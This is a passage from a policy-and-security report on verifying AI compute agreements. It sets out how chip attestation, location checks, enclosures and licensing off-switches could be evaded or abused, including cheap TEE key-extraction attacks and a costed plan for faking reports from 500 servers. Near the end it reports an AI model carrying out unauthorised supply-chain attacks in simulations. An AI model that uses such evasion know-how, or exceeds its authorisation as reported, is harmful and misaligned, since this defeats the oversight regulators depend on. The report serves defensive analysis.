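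If the developer publishes commitments as training proceeds, their timing reveals roughly how long each step takes, and a long gap suggests that something has gone wrong. The volume of traffic grows with the number of layers. The protocol uses this to catch a developer whose model is deeper than declared, but an outsider who measured the traffic could also use it to estimate the model's depth. Publishing commitments in batches would hide some of the timing, but it would give the developer longer to alter its records before they became fixed.

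The paper's privacy guarantee applies to proofs that the developer gives one after another within a single audit. It does not extend in general to several audits running at the same time, which could easily happen if a company answered to regulators in different countries.

A verifier can uncover a secret by asking repeated questions, even if every proof works perfectly. Suppose a developer used 6.3 × 10^25 operations and wants to reveal only that the total is below 10^26. The verifier can narrow down the total by repeatedly asking whether it is below a new threshold, with the developer proving each answer.

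| Threshold | Is the total below it? | Range the verifier now knows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | No | 5 to 10 × 10^25 |
| 7.5 × 10^25 | Yes | 5 to 7.5 × 10^25 |
| 6.25 × 10^25 | No | 6.25 to 7.5 × 10^25 |
| 6.875 × 10^25 | Yes | 6.25 to 6.875 × 10^25 |

Each answer halves the range, so after n answers:

width of the range = 10^26 ÷ 2^n

Ten answers would narrow the range of possible totals to about 10^23, or less than 0.2 per cent of the true total. Each proof would have revealed only whether one statement was true, as designed. Several regulators with different thresholds could get the same result by sharing their answers. Refusing to answer might not help the developer much, because the verifier could take a refusal as a sign that the total was above the threshold.

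The simplest protection is to agree on the thresholds before training and allow no others. If a treaty used only 10^25 and 10^26, the verifier could learn from the answers only which of three ranges the total fell into. The June 2026 protocol has the developer publish its limit in advance, but it also attaches a public running count of operations to each step's proof, which would give the verifier the total without repeated questions. To keep the total secret, the designers would have to hide that count inside the proof.

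## Whether chip security holds against the chip's owner

Location pings, attestation reports, flexHEG devices and attested network cards all rely on a chip that keeps its private key secret from its owner. An owner who extracted the key could sign false reports.

Most of the evidence on whether chip security holds against the chip's owner comes from the trusted execution environments in Intel and AMD server processors, which researchers have attacked for years. These processors matter for AI verification because they load the software in an AI server and pass work to the AI chips.

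### A different kind of suspect

A cloud provider that offers TEEs usually owns the machine and also runs the hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE, explains that the security model treats the provider's hypervisor as untrusted but assumes the provider will not attack the hardware.

This is a reasonable assumption for a cloud business. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on these systems at Google. She argued that a provider would be foolish to order its staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy the business. A state that wants to hide a training run has different incentives.

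| | Commercial cloud | AI verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who relies on the TEE | A customer renting the machine | A regulator or a rival state |
| Who might cheat | Remote attackers, other customers, the provider's system software | The machine's owner, perhaps with a government's help |
| Who guards the building | A company that the model trusts not to attack its hardware | The suspect |
| Time available for an attack | Perhaps a few minutes, for a dishonest technician | Months, with spare machines to practise on |
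| Role of the manufacturer | Everyone trusts it | One side's government may have power over it |

Gloria Z adds that a state may have had access to the data centre long before any inspector arrived. An attestation report can't rule this out. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that these reports contain no evidence that the machine is somewhere safe from physical attack.

### What a TEE guarantees

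Gloria Z's analysis, the most direct treatment of TEEs for AI governance, first describes their strengths. Measured start-up keeps a record of which software a machine loaded, and memory encryption stops the owner's other software from reading the data.

Both guarantees have limits even if nobody tampers with the hardware. The record covers only what the designers chose to measure. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI service and found that gaps in the measurement were a major source of vulnerabilities. For example, if an optional setting turned off a program's monitoring and the measurement left out that setting, the verifier would see the right program and wrongly conclude that the monitoring was on. The record also describes the machine only at start-up, so someone who later took over its operating system might replace files without changing the record.

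Encryption hides the contents of memory but not how a program accesses it, and researchers have extracted secrets from these access patterns. Verification can make this worse, because a verifier might want to read the chip's performance counters to check how much work the chip did, and those counters can also leak information about the data.

Gloria Z thinks engineers can fix most of these problems. Bugs, outdated software and gaps in the measurement have known remedies. Other improvements, such as open chip designs or processors that give up some speed for security, would take more money and commitment. Two problems have no settled solution: accounting for all the computing in a data centre, and trusting the companies that create the chips' keys.

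### Why auditing the hardware is the hardest part

Gloria Z considers the biggest problem to be that outsiders can't inspect the hardware. If a developer publishes its source code and build instructions, an auditor can build the program and check that its hash matches the one in the attestation report. Nobody outside the manufacturer can do the same for a chip. A government could send an auditor into the factory, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

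If an agreement between the United States and China relied on American chips, the United States might trust the manufacturer but would have to worry about what the owner did to machines in a Chinese data centre. For machines in an American data centre, China would have to worry about the manufacturer as well as the owner, because the US government might press the manufacturer to certify a false key. A false key could leave China with no assurance even if the chip resisted every physical attack.

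Manufacturers have the means to forge attestations. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) states that the maker of a server processor knows either the processor's attestation key or the secret used to derive it. NVIDIA says it destroys its copies of its chips' private keys, but it could still certify new keys. An engineer at Ritual suggests that the US government could secretly order a manufacturer to hand over the keys for particular machines, but calls this speculative.

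Open chip designs would help. Gloria Z was pessimistic about them until companies began supporting projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security chips. Some are already used in commercial products, including Chromebooks. But a published design doesn't show that the factory followed it, and these security chips are much simpler than an AI processor.

Another idea is to generate a chip's key from tiny physical variations in its silicon, so that the manufacturer never has to install one. One research programme to build a signing chip that works this way is due to take four years, according to the Ritual engineer's post. A complete TEE of this kind still needs a feasibility study.

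### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025, researchers have published at least four cheap physical attacks on server TEEs and one that needs only software. In the table, DDR4 is the older generation of server memory and DDR5 is the current one.

| Attack | Products | What the attacker needs | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access for under 45 minutes and equipment costing less than $1,000 | Secrecy of the attestation key |
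| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access | Privacy of protected data; AMD's start-up measurement |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access, control of the operating system and equipment costing less than $1,000 | Secrecy of Intel's attestation key and of keys in AMD's protected virtual machines |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the machine's firmware, but no physical access | Privacy of protected data; attestation |
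| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit, control of the system software and $159 in parts | Integrity of memory; attestation on TDX |

Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company took a key from a machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work, according to the paper, had put the cost at about $170,000. With the key, they could sign reports about any software on any computer, even without TEE protection.

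Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that TEE.fail takes three minutes, while the Ritual engineer's post gives about 15. Either is short enough for a dishonest technician to carry out the attack, and an owner has no time limit. The attack also requires control of the operating system, which an owner already has.

TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA's attestation, though less directly. Chuang and colleagues did not need to extract a key from an NVIDIA chip. They presented an attestation report from an NVIDIA chip in another computer as if it came from their own, and passed NVIDIA's check while running work without any TEE protection. A genuine report from an AI chip is therefore of little use for checking a workload if the verifier can't trust the server around it.

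The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel said that physical attacks were outside the design limits it published in 2021, and that it would not list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel kept to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope and does not plan a fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). This is a fair answer to a cloud customer, but a verifier who relies on these processors to resist attacks by their owner is using them for something their makers say they can't do.

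Intel recommended an optional memory-protection mode against attacks like Battering RAM. In September 2026, a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, an attack that this mode only partly prevents. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mode stops attackers from tampering with somebody else's virtual machine, but not from forging the start-up measurement of their own. A dishonest AI developer would want to forge that measurement. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that DDRop is the first such attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, while earlier ones only read its data.

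Software flaws are easier to deal with. Researchers at ETH Zurich told AMD about the Fabricked attack in August 2025 and published it the following April. Fabricked also let a malicious host forge attestation reports, but AMD issued firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. A verifier can reject reports from machines with the old firmware. The physical attacks exploit the memory-encryption hardware, which Intel has said it can't change with an update.

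New hardware could help, but with trade-offs in speed and memory capacity. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this type of attack, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel dropped it partly because it was slow. Its replacement for servers protects up to a terabyte but uses weaker encryption. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

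### How far one stolen key goes

The damage from a stolen key depends on what the verifier checks. If the verifier accepts a report from any genuine chip, one key can produce false reports for an entire data centre. But each server processor has an identity number that the manufacturer ties to its key, so a forged report still carries the number of the processor whose key was stolen. A verifier who kept a register of processors and expected one report from each would notice if 500 servers used the same number, so the owner would have to extract 500 keys to fool that verifier.

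Keys that many machines share are much more dangerous than keys unique to one machine. Secret Network, a blockchain service, gave every participating machine the same master key. Chuang and colleagues attacked one machine and obtained the key that protected all of them. A verification system should therefore avoid storing on any chip a secret that would help an attacker deceive the verifier about other chips.

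Location checks also depend on each chip's own key. If a smuggler moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, forwarding the verifier's number there and back would take too long, so the smuggler would have to copy the chip's key onto a device in Singapore that could answer instead. Each additional smuggled chip would require another stolen key. None of the five attacks took an identity key from an NVIDIA chip, so they don't show that a smuggler could do this today.

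Verifiers can also end up connected to the wrong machine. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted internet connection, and none prevented an attacker from redirecting the connection to another machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The protocol checks which software the server is running but not where the server is.

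### Who can revoke a key

Revoking a key stops the verifier from accepting it, but someone first has to know it has leaked. A cloud provider that discovers a theft has good reason to report it, but an owner who stole a key from their own chip does not. The verifier would have to detect the theft another way, perhaps from a broken seal, an informant or two machines using the same identity.

Revocation by the manufacturer can also be slow. Sakurai proposes that the organisation responsible for a machine issue a certificate for its processor, which the organisation could withdraw immediately if something went wrong. In tests, checking the certificate added about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. Both schemes are meant to show that a machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation, so they would not help if the organisation were the suspect. Sakurai explicitly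 excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines.

A neutral party could hold the machines instead. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes running checks on confidential software inside a TEE, says that nobody with a reason to cheat should have physical access to the computer, and suggests using a cloud provider. That could work for a small computer that checks evidence, but not for the data centres under inspection, because the companies a regulator would want to check own some of the largest ones.

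The blockchain industry reached much the same conclusion. Some of its networks had let anyone with a valid attestation report join. According to the Ritual engineer's post, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had other entry controls or added them. One alternative, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, sends witnesses to confirm which company holds a particular processor. A treaty inspector would do something similar, but each processor requires a visit.

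An inspector might be able to recover from an earlier theft of a chip's keys. Intel's server processors have a factory reset that creates a new identity. The inspector could watch the owner reset each processor, register the new identities and seal the machines. Any keys the owner had stolen before the visit would then be useless. NVIDIA, by contrast, burns the identity key into fuses on its AI chips, so if an owner extracted that key, the verifier would probably have to stop accepting the chip.

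### Cheating with thousands of chips

Supporters of hardware verification can reply that it doesn't have to protect every chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. An owner who broke into one server would gain little, and breaking into hundreds should be expensive and hard to hide.

The published figures suggest that expense would not be much of an obstacle. Suppose an owner with 20,000 AI chips declares all of them but wants to use 4,000 secretly, enough to pass the EU's compute threshold in about 100 days. With eight chips in each server, the owner would have to forge reports for 500 servers. At 15 minutes each, and with one $1,000 set of equipment, the work would take:

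500 × 15 minutes = 125 hours

One technician could do that in about three working weeks. If the owner used DDRop and left a device in each server, the parts would cost about $80,000. For comparison, 4,000 chips would cost about $180 million at the per-chip price of the GB300 shipment that Bloomberg described.

This estimate is rough because the timings come from laboratories, the $159 for DDRop leaves out labour and research, and a working data centre would probably be harder to tamper with. The attacks also target the server's processor, so a system that relied only on keys in the AI chips would require a different attack. But even if each server took ten times as long, four people could finish in about two months.

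The argument about visibility is stronger, but it depends on who controls security at the site. The Ritual engineer's post calls physical attacks on big cloud providers "loud" because an intruder has to get equipment past guards and cameras and then recover the data. A dishonest owner employs the guards and controls the cameras. The owner still risks exposure by a whistleblower, but a team of four might keep the secret.

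An inspector might find a DDRop device, since it has to stay in the server. If an attacker steals a key and then removes the equipment, the only evidence left may be signs that someone opened the machine. The claim that large-scale cheating would be visible therefore depends heavily on seals and enclosures.

### Testing the enclosures

Very little is known about how well tamper-evident enclosures would work on AI servers. Ansari found no physical-attack tests of the full flexHEG design, and its designers doubt that today's best enclosures would stop a state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the design and manufacture of suitable server enclosures as an unsolved problem. It predicts that owners will be able to get around both chip-based checks and external monitors until there is substantial progress.

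An enclosure doesn't have to be perfect. If the owner has opened a fraction f of the enclosures, an inspector who examines one of them has a probability d of noticing, and inspectors examine k at random, then:

chance of catching the owner = 1 − (1 − f × d)^k

In the example above, the owner opened 500 of 2,500 servers, so f is 20 per cent. The table shows what 30 inspections would achieve.

| Chance that an inspector notices an opened enclosure | Chance of catching the owner |
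|---|---|
| 90% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 96% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 6% |

Even a mediocre seal would therefore be useful against cheating on this scale. But if the owner finds a way to open and reseal the enclosure without leaving a trace, that method would work on all 500 servers, and extra inspections would hardly help.

A good test would measure d against a capable attacker. A well-funded team would get dozens of identical enclosures and months to practise. It would then take a fresh batch, open some of the enclosures, steal a key or install a device, and close them again. Inspectors who didn't know which ones had been opened would examine the whole batch. If the team opened 30 and the inspectors caught them all, the inspectors could be about 95 per cent confident of missing fewer than one in ten openings by the same method. The test should also record how much each additional break-in costs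 once the team knows how, because 500 servers would be cheap to attack if only the first were difficult.

False alarms matter too. If inspectors wrongly reported tampering in 1 per cent of untampered enclosures, a full inspection of 2,500 servers would produce about 25 false accusations. The test should therefore include enclosures that have spent months in a working data centre, where heat, vibration and repairs might damage the seals.

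*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that companies, intelligence agencies or a NIST contest could try to break verification systems. For a treaty, each side would probably need its own team to attack the enclosures, because it couldn't rely on its rival to disclose a way to open them undetected.

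## What an attacker could do with the verifier's access

Chip security matters to honest owners too, because an attacker might gain the verifier's access and use it against them. The attacker could read confidential information, produce false evidence, install malicious firmware or shut down many chips at once. Each of these attacks requires different access and has a parallel elsewhere in computing.

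| Failure | Access the attacker needs | Closest case so far |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A chip register or monitoring data; for a model's weights, a processor on the chip's data path | Espionage through SolarWinds' monitoring software, 2020 |
| False evidence | A signing key, or the records the verifier compares reports with | Malware signed with stolen NVIDIA certificates, 2022 |
| Malicious updates | The manufacturer's update process, or a firmware signing key and a way to deliver the firmware | SolarWinds again; a 2023 leak of MSI's firmware keys, with no known misuse |
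| Mass disabling | A licensing system, a remote shutdown function or an update channel | Remote wiping of Stryker's devices, 2026; the accidental CrowdStrike outage, 2024 |

None of these cases involved a verification function in an AI chip, so for AI chips all four failures remain hypothetical.

### Reading what the verifier can read

Even a simple location check creates a map of where the chips are. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence also records how busy the chips are, how heavily they use their memory and the links between them, and which software and drivers each server runs, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

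A foreign intelligence service could check these records for a sudden rise in activity across thousands of linked chips, which might mean that a large training run had started. It could also use the software versions to find servers that still had known flaws. In a war, the locations could serve as a list of targets, although satellites can find many large sites anyway.

Government records would be another target, such as the chip register that the Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to keep. In 2020, hackers broke into the department through SolarWinds software (SiliconANGLE, 2020), which federal agencies had installed to monitor their own networks.

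The owner may not notice a disclosure, because everything keeps working. The owner also cannot undo it, because the attacker still knows where the chips are even after the owner fixes the software.

Stealing a model's weights usually requires deeper access. FlexHEG would encrypt the weights so that only approved devices could decrypt them, which would stop an ordinary thief. But an attacker who controlled the list of approved devices could add their own device, and would then need only a copy of the encrypted file.

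Even a licensing system, which never sees the model, opens a small channel out of the data centre. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes that each chip send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers when it requests a licence, and acknowledges that this may worry owners who keep their data centres disconnected. Encrypted data looks random, so a sabotaged chip could send stolen data instead. If 10,000 chips each requested two licences a day, they could send:

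10,000 × 2 × 10 kilobytes = 200 megabytes a day

At that rate, copying out the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 11 years. An encryption key is typically only 32 bytes long, so a single request could carry more than 300 keys. The channel would be of little use for stealing a model, but a thief who already had the encrypted file could use it to steal the key.

### False evidence

In 2022 the group Lapsus$ stole what it claimed was a terabyte of files from NVIDIA and leaked 20 gigabytes of them. The leak included two certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows drivers and programs, one valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Within days, attackers were using the certificates to make malware look like genuine NVIDIA software. *Malware now using stolen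 NVIDIA code signing certificates* (Dissent, 2022) lists backdoors and hacking tools among the signed files.

Both leaked Nvidia certificates had expired, and Windows normally rejects software signed with an expired certificate. But ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows applied this rule only to certificates issued after 29 July 2015. AI verifiers might create a similar loophole by relaxing their rules to let old chips keep reporting.

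The stolen certificates were for Windows software, so an attacker could not have used them to produce an attestation report from a chip. To do that, an attacker would need a chip's own key or the ability to certify a new one. They could instead alter the verifier's list of approved software so that machines running forbidden software would pass and compliant machines would fail.

A state breaking an agreement would want reports that falsely cleared it. Such reports would harm the other parties, who might not find out for years because nobody would have a reason to complain.

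An attacker could also use false evidence to frame someone who had followed the rules. A government might do this to justify leaving an agreement, or a smuggler might do it to send investigators after another company. With location pings, the attacker might not need a key, because anyone who controlled part of the network could delay a chip's replies. Suppose a chip in Singapore normally answers in 8 milliseconds and the attacker adds 20. At the speed of light in fibre, the greatest possible distance becomes:

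28 × 200 ÷ 2 = 2,800 kilometres

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so the ping would no longer show that the chip was outside China. The owner could prove where the chip was by letting an inspector see it. A forged report about a training run that ended a year ago would be much harder to disprove, unless the owner had kept separate records that the verifier would trust.

### Malicious updates

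An attacker who could install firmware on a flexHEG device might be able to cause any of the other three failures. Malicious firmware might copy the weights, report false totals or block legitimate work.

The SolarWinds intrusion shows how an attacker can get malicious code into an official update. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), from the US Congress's audit office, gives most of the sequence:

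1. In September 2019, Russia's foreign intelligence service began breaking into SolarWinds' networks. It first put test code into Orion, the company's monitoring software.
2. From February 2020, the intruders hid a backdoor in a file that SolarWinds later included in its updates.
3. SolarWinds released the updates without knowing about the backdoor. The security company FireEye found that they carried SolarWinds' digital signature, with dates from March to May 2020, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020).
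4. Nearly 18,000 customers received an infected update, and the intruders picked out a small number of them to spy on.
5. FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and traced it to Orion. The US government ordered agencies to act on 13 December.

SolarWinds estimated that the intruders went on to attack fewer than 100 of these customers, and a National Security Council official counted nine federal agencies among the victims, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* gives slightly higher figures of about 100 companies, including Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, and about a dozen agencies. By either estimate, the intruders used only a tiny fraction of the backdoors they had installed, which probably helped them avoid discovery.

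The SolarWinds attackers didn't have to steal a signing key, because SolarWinds signed the infected updates itself. Keeping the key in a secure vault would not have prevented the attack. Requiring several organisations to sign each update would help only if at least one of them checked the code independently.

The backdoor worked only on networks with an internet connection. A disconnected data centre would have been safe from this kind of spying, but malicious firmware could still stop its chips on a preset date.

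The MSI leak shows what can happen when thieves get the keys. Attackers stole files from the computer maker in March 2023 and later published them. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) reports firmware signing keys for 57 products and, for 166 products, keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks the first firmware a computer loads. Earlier reports based on Binarly's work, including Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* and Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years*, put the Boot Guard figure at 116. Intel told ServeTheHome (2023) that it was investigating the researchers' claims.

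Computers with Boot Guard store a fingerprint of the manufacturer's public key in permanent fuses. This prevents an attacker from substituting a different key, but it can also prevent the manufacturer from replacing a stolen one. According to Binarly, revoking such a key can take years or be impossible by design. In 2023, keys that had leaked from another manufacturer the year before still worked on many devices, including some made by Intel and the server maker Supermicro.

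Binarly checked the firmware on MSI's website and found no malicious code. An attacker using the stolen keys would still have had to get altered firmware onto a victim's machine.

Owners can partly protect themselves by delaying updates until others have tried them, though flexHEG's proposed three-month deadline for updates would limit this. Three months would have been too short in the SolarWinds case, where about eight months passed between the first infected updates and FireEye's discovery. Malicious firmware on a chip could be even harder to find, because it can give false information to all the software above it. The owner could safely reinstall clean firmware only if the attacker had not altered the code beneath it.

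### Shutting down many chips

The security company CrowdStrike runs software with deep access to its customers' Windows computers. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a routine update that crashed them, as its *Executive Summary* (2024) acknowledges. The program meant to check such updates had a flaw and missed the error, according to TechTarget. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The crashes still grounded flights, froze cash machines and led to cancelled cancer operations, The Stack reported.

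CrowdStrike withdrew the update, but many computers had already installed it. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97 per cent of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. An attacker who wanted to cause lasting damage would presumably have made recovery harder.

In March 2026, attackers disabled devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company. A source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers appeared to have used Microsoft Intune, a service companies use to manage employees' devices. ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems, Mass Device Data Wiped* reports that they took over administrator accounts, created new ones with full control, and ordered Intune to erase the devices.

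Paganini (2026) reported in *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* that the attackers had wiped tens of thousands of devices and that Stryker's electronic ordering was still offline days later. The company's medical products were unaffected. Handala, the pro-Palestinian group that claimed responsibility, said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems (McCann, 2026, *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*), but nobody appears to have confirmed that number.

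The attack on Stryker supports NVIDIA's argument against kill switches, but it weakens David Reber's distinction between hidden controls and optional features such as remote wiping. Intune's wipe function was a documented part of a service Stryker had chosen to use, and the attackers still used it against the company.

A licensing system for AI chips could fail in several ways. Petrie considers three attacks on the systems outside the chip:

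| Attack | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the licence key | The thief can issue unlimited licences, so nobody can switch off the thief's chips | Difficult, because the chips go on accepting the stolen key |
| Destroying every copy of the key | Chips stop permanently when their licences run out | None |
| Cutting off communication | Chips stop when their licences run out | Deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device |

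Stealing the key would be more useful to someone who wanted to keep chips running than to someone who wanted to stop them. Destroying the key would be very damaging because Petrie's design builds the matching public key permanently into the circuits. This makes the off-switch harder to bypass, but it also means nobody can give the chips a replacement key.

Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communication. But in this design a chip's remaining allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. An attacker who cut the power and the licensing connection together could stop a data centre immediately, and the chips would stay off until new licences arrived.

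To protect the licence key, Petrie suggests dividing control among several parties. Suppose *n* parties each hold one share with no backup, and any *k* of them can issue a licence. A thief needs *k* shares, whereas a saboteur has to destroy:

n − k + 1 shares

If five governments each hold a share and any three shares can issue a licence, a thief would need to steal three shares and a saboteur would need to destroy three. If all five shares were required, the thief would need every one, but the saboteur could disable all the chips by destroying just one. Any one government could also disable the chips by refusing to cooperate. Backing up the shares makes sabotage harder but gives thieves more copies to target.

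The cost depends heavily on whether the shutdown is permanent. Replacing 100,000 GB300 chips at roughly $45,000 each would cost $4.5 billion. If the chips normally last four years, a ten-day outage would waste about $31 million of their value. Lost business could cost much more, and neither figure might include the harm to people who relied on the chips.

The Chip Security Act covers only certain advanced chips and products containing them, so the Center for Cybersecurity Policy exaggerates when it warns that attackers could render all American-made semiconductors useless. Using different keys for different batches, as Petrie proposes, would further limit the damage. Still, a hostile state might want to disable even one large batch during a crisis, and criminals might threaten to do so for a ransom. The owners would notice immediately but might be unable to do anything about it.

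### Who might attack

O'Gara and colleagues expect that AI developers and governments will have strong reasons to attack verification hardware, because evading verification could bring large economic or military advantages. An intelligence service might prefer to leave the system running and secretly read its data, as Russia did with SolarWinds. It could also save a shutdown function for later, since using it once would reveal the compromise and owners would then remove it if they could.

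Insiders might already have legitimate access to keys, update software or chip records, and foreign governments could try to recruit them or gain their trust. In November 2026 NVIDIA's board opened an inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence effort had targeted the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The inquiry is not evidence that anyone stole a key. The board said it had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets were affected, and Reuters could not verify the press report behind the inquiry, according to The Korea Times' *What we know about Nvidia's probe into CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

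The authority that runs the system could misuse it without breaking in. A government might use location records for ordinary espionage, or withhold licences from a country during a trade dispute. Every signature would be valid, so technical checks would not reveal a problem. A chip's owner would notice if the chip were disabled, but might not notice if its data had gone to an intelligence agency. These abuses remain hypothetical for AI chips.

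AI agents could also carry out some of these attacks. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and another simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

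According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI cautioned that its capability tests do not show how well AI would perform against defended company systems. But if agents make skilled attacks cheaper, more groups could attempt something like the SolarWinds intrusion. Internet-connected systems, such as chip registers and update servers, would probably be the most exposed. A key on a disconnected computer would be harder for an agent to steal without help from someone who could enter the building.

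## Whether the access can be made narrow and kept narrow

An attacker who takes over a verification channel can use only the functions that its designers built in or that someone can add later. The simplest safeguard is therefore to leave out remote control. A chip could sign a random number along with its identity and firmware version, and have no verification command that reads a model, changes a setting or stops a workload. Someone who stole the verifier's credentials could then only request reports. If a chip failed a check, the government would respond by sending an inspector, fining the seller or refusing the next export licence.

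The weak point is the firmware, because anyone who can install new firmware can add the commands that were left out. A reporting function therefore stays narrow only as long as somebody controls the updates. Most of the other safeguards are ways of controlling firmware updates.

### An open root of trust

Caliptra, a project started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, shows how several of these safeguards fit together. It publishes the design of a small root of trust that manufacturers can build into a larger chip. Ansari notes that flexHEG's designers recommend either Caliptra or a similar project, OpenTitan, for the guarantee processor. Caliptra identifies the chip, measures its firmware and signs reports, but it doesn't count operations or estimate location. In outline, it starts up like this:

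1. Permanent code runs first and derives the chip's identity from a secret in the fuses.
2. This code checks the next piece of firmware against the manufacturer's public key, using a fingerprint of the key in the fuses, as Intel's Boot Guard does.
3. It can also check a second signature, made with the owner's key.
4. It rejects firmware older than a minimum version recorded in the fuses, which stops anyone from reinstalling a version with a known flaw.
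5. It measures the firmware and derives a new signing key from the result. Altered firmware gets a different key and can't sign as the original.

The owner can also add random data to the chip after delivery, which Caliptra uses to derive a second identity. The manufacturer doesn't know the random data and the owner doesn't know the secret in the fuses, so neither can work out the second identity's key alone. This partly addresses the risk that a manufacturer might forge reports, though a manufacturer and an owner from the same country could still forge them together.

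An open root of trust such as Caliptra also leaves most of an AI chip closed. Caliptra can report exactly which firmware the chip loaded, but not what that firmware does, and it could not stop a manufacturer from adding a separate, undocumented route to the chip's memory or power supply.

### Updates that outsiders can check

If a manufacturer publishes its firmware's source code, outsiders can look for hidden functions. To confirm that the chip runs the program they read, they need a reproducible build, in which the same source code and tools always give the same bits and therefore the same hash. A reproducible build would reveal changes an intruder made to the software on the company's build machine, as the SolarWinds attackers did. It wouldn't reveal a flaw in the source code that every reviewer missed. NVIDIA has published the code of its Fleet Intelligence agent, but the agent relies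 on closed firmware inside the chip.

A manufacturer, or a government pressuring one, could still publish a harmless update and send a different, validly signed one to a single customer. A public log wouldn't block the malicious update, but would make it hard to hide. The manufacturer adds the hash of every release to a Merkle tree, and the chip installs an update only if it comes with proof that its hash is in the tree, so the attacker has to leave a public trace. Independent watchers compare their copies of the tree's root hash, so the manufacturer can't show one log to the target and another to everyone else. Web browsers have relied on similar logs for years to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

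Owner consent adds a delay in which someone might notice that trace. If the chip requires the owner's signature as well as the manufacturer's, a thief with only the manufacturer's key can't push firmware to it, and the owner can test each update on a few machines first. But a dishonest owner will refuse any update that closes a loophole they are using. FlexHEG's designers suggested blocking chips that go too long without an update, which reintroduces remote control.

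A narrower remedy is to let the chips keep running but have the verifier reject reports from old firmware after a published date. The owner can still refuse the update but can't hide the refusal, because every report includes the version number. This works on a company that wants to keep buying chips, but it does nothing about chips already smuggled into China.

### Dividing the keys

Using a separate update key for each fleet limits how many chips one theft can expose. Suppose a manufacturer has sold a million chips, and each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year. With one key for all the chips, the manufacturer has a 1 per cent chance of losing control of the whole million that year. With 100 keys for 10,000 chips each, the chance of at least one theft rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, if the thefts are independent.

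The average number of chips exposed is 10,000 a year whether there is one key or 100 separate keys. Separate keys make small losses more common and a national disaster much less likely, which is probably a good trade for power companies and hospitals. The benefit depends on storing the keys apart, since a thief who broke into a vault holding all 100 would again have access to all one million chips. Huizenga's text for the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department vary the required mechanisms by region and by company, so American law need not prevent separate fleets.

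Shared approval protects each key. Suppose five organisations hold shares of an update key, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of being compromised. If any one of them can approve an update alone, the yearly risk is:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9 per cent

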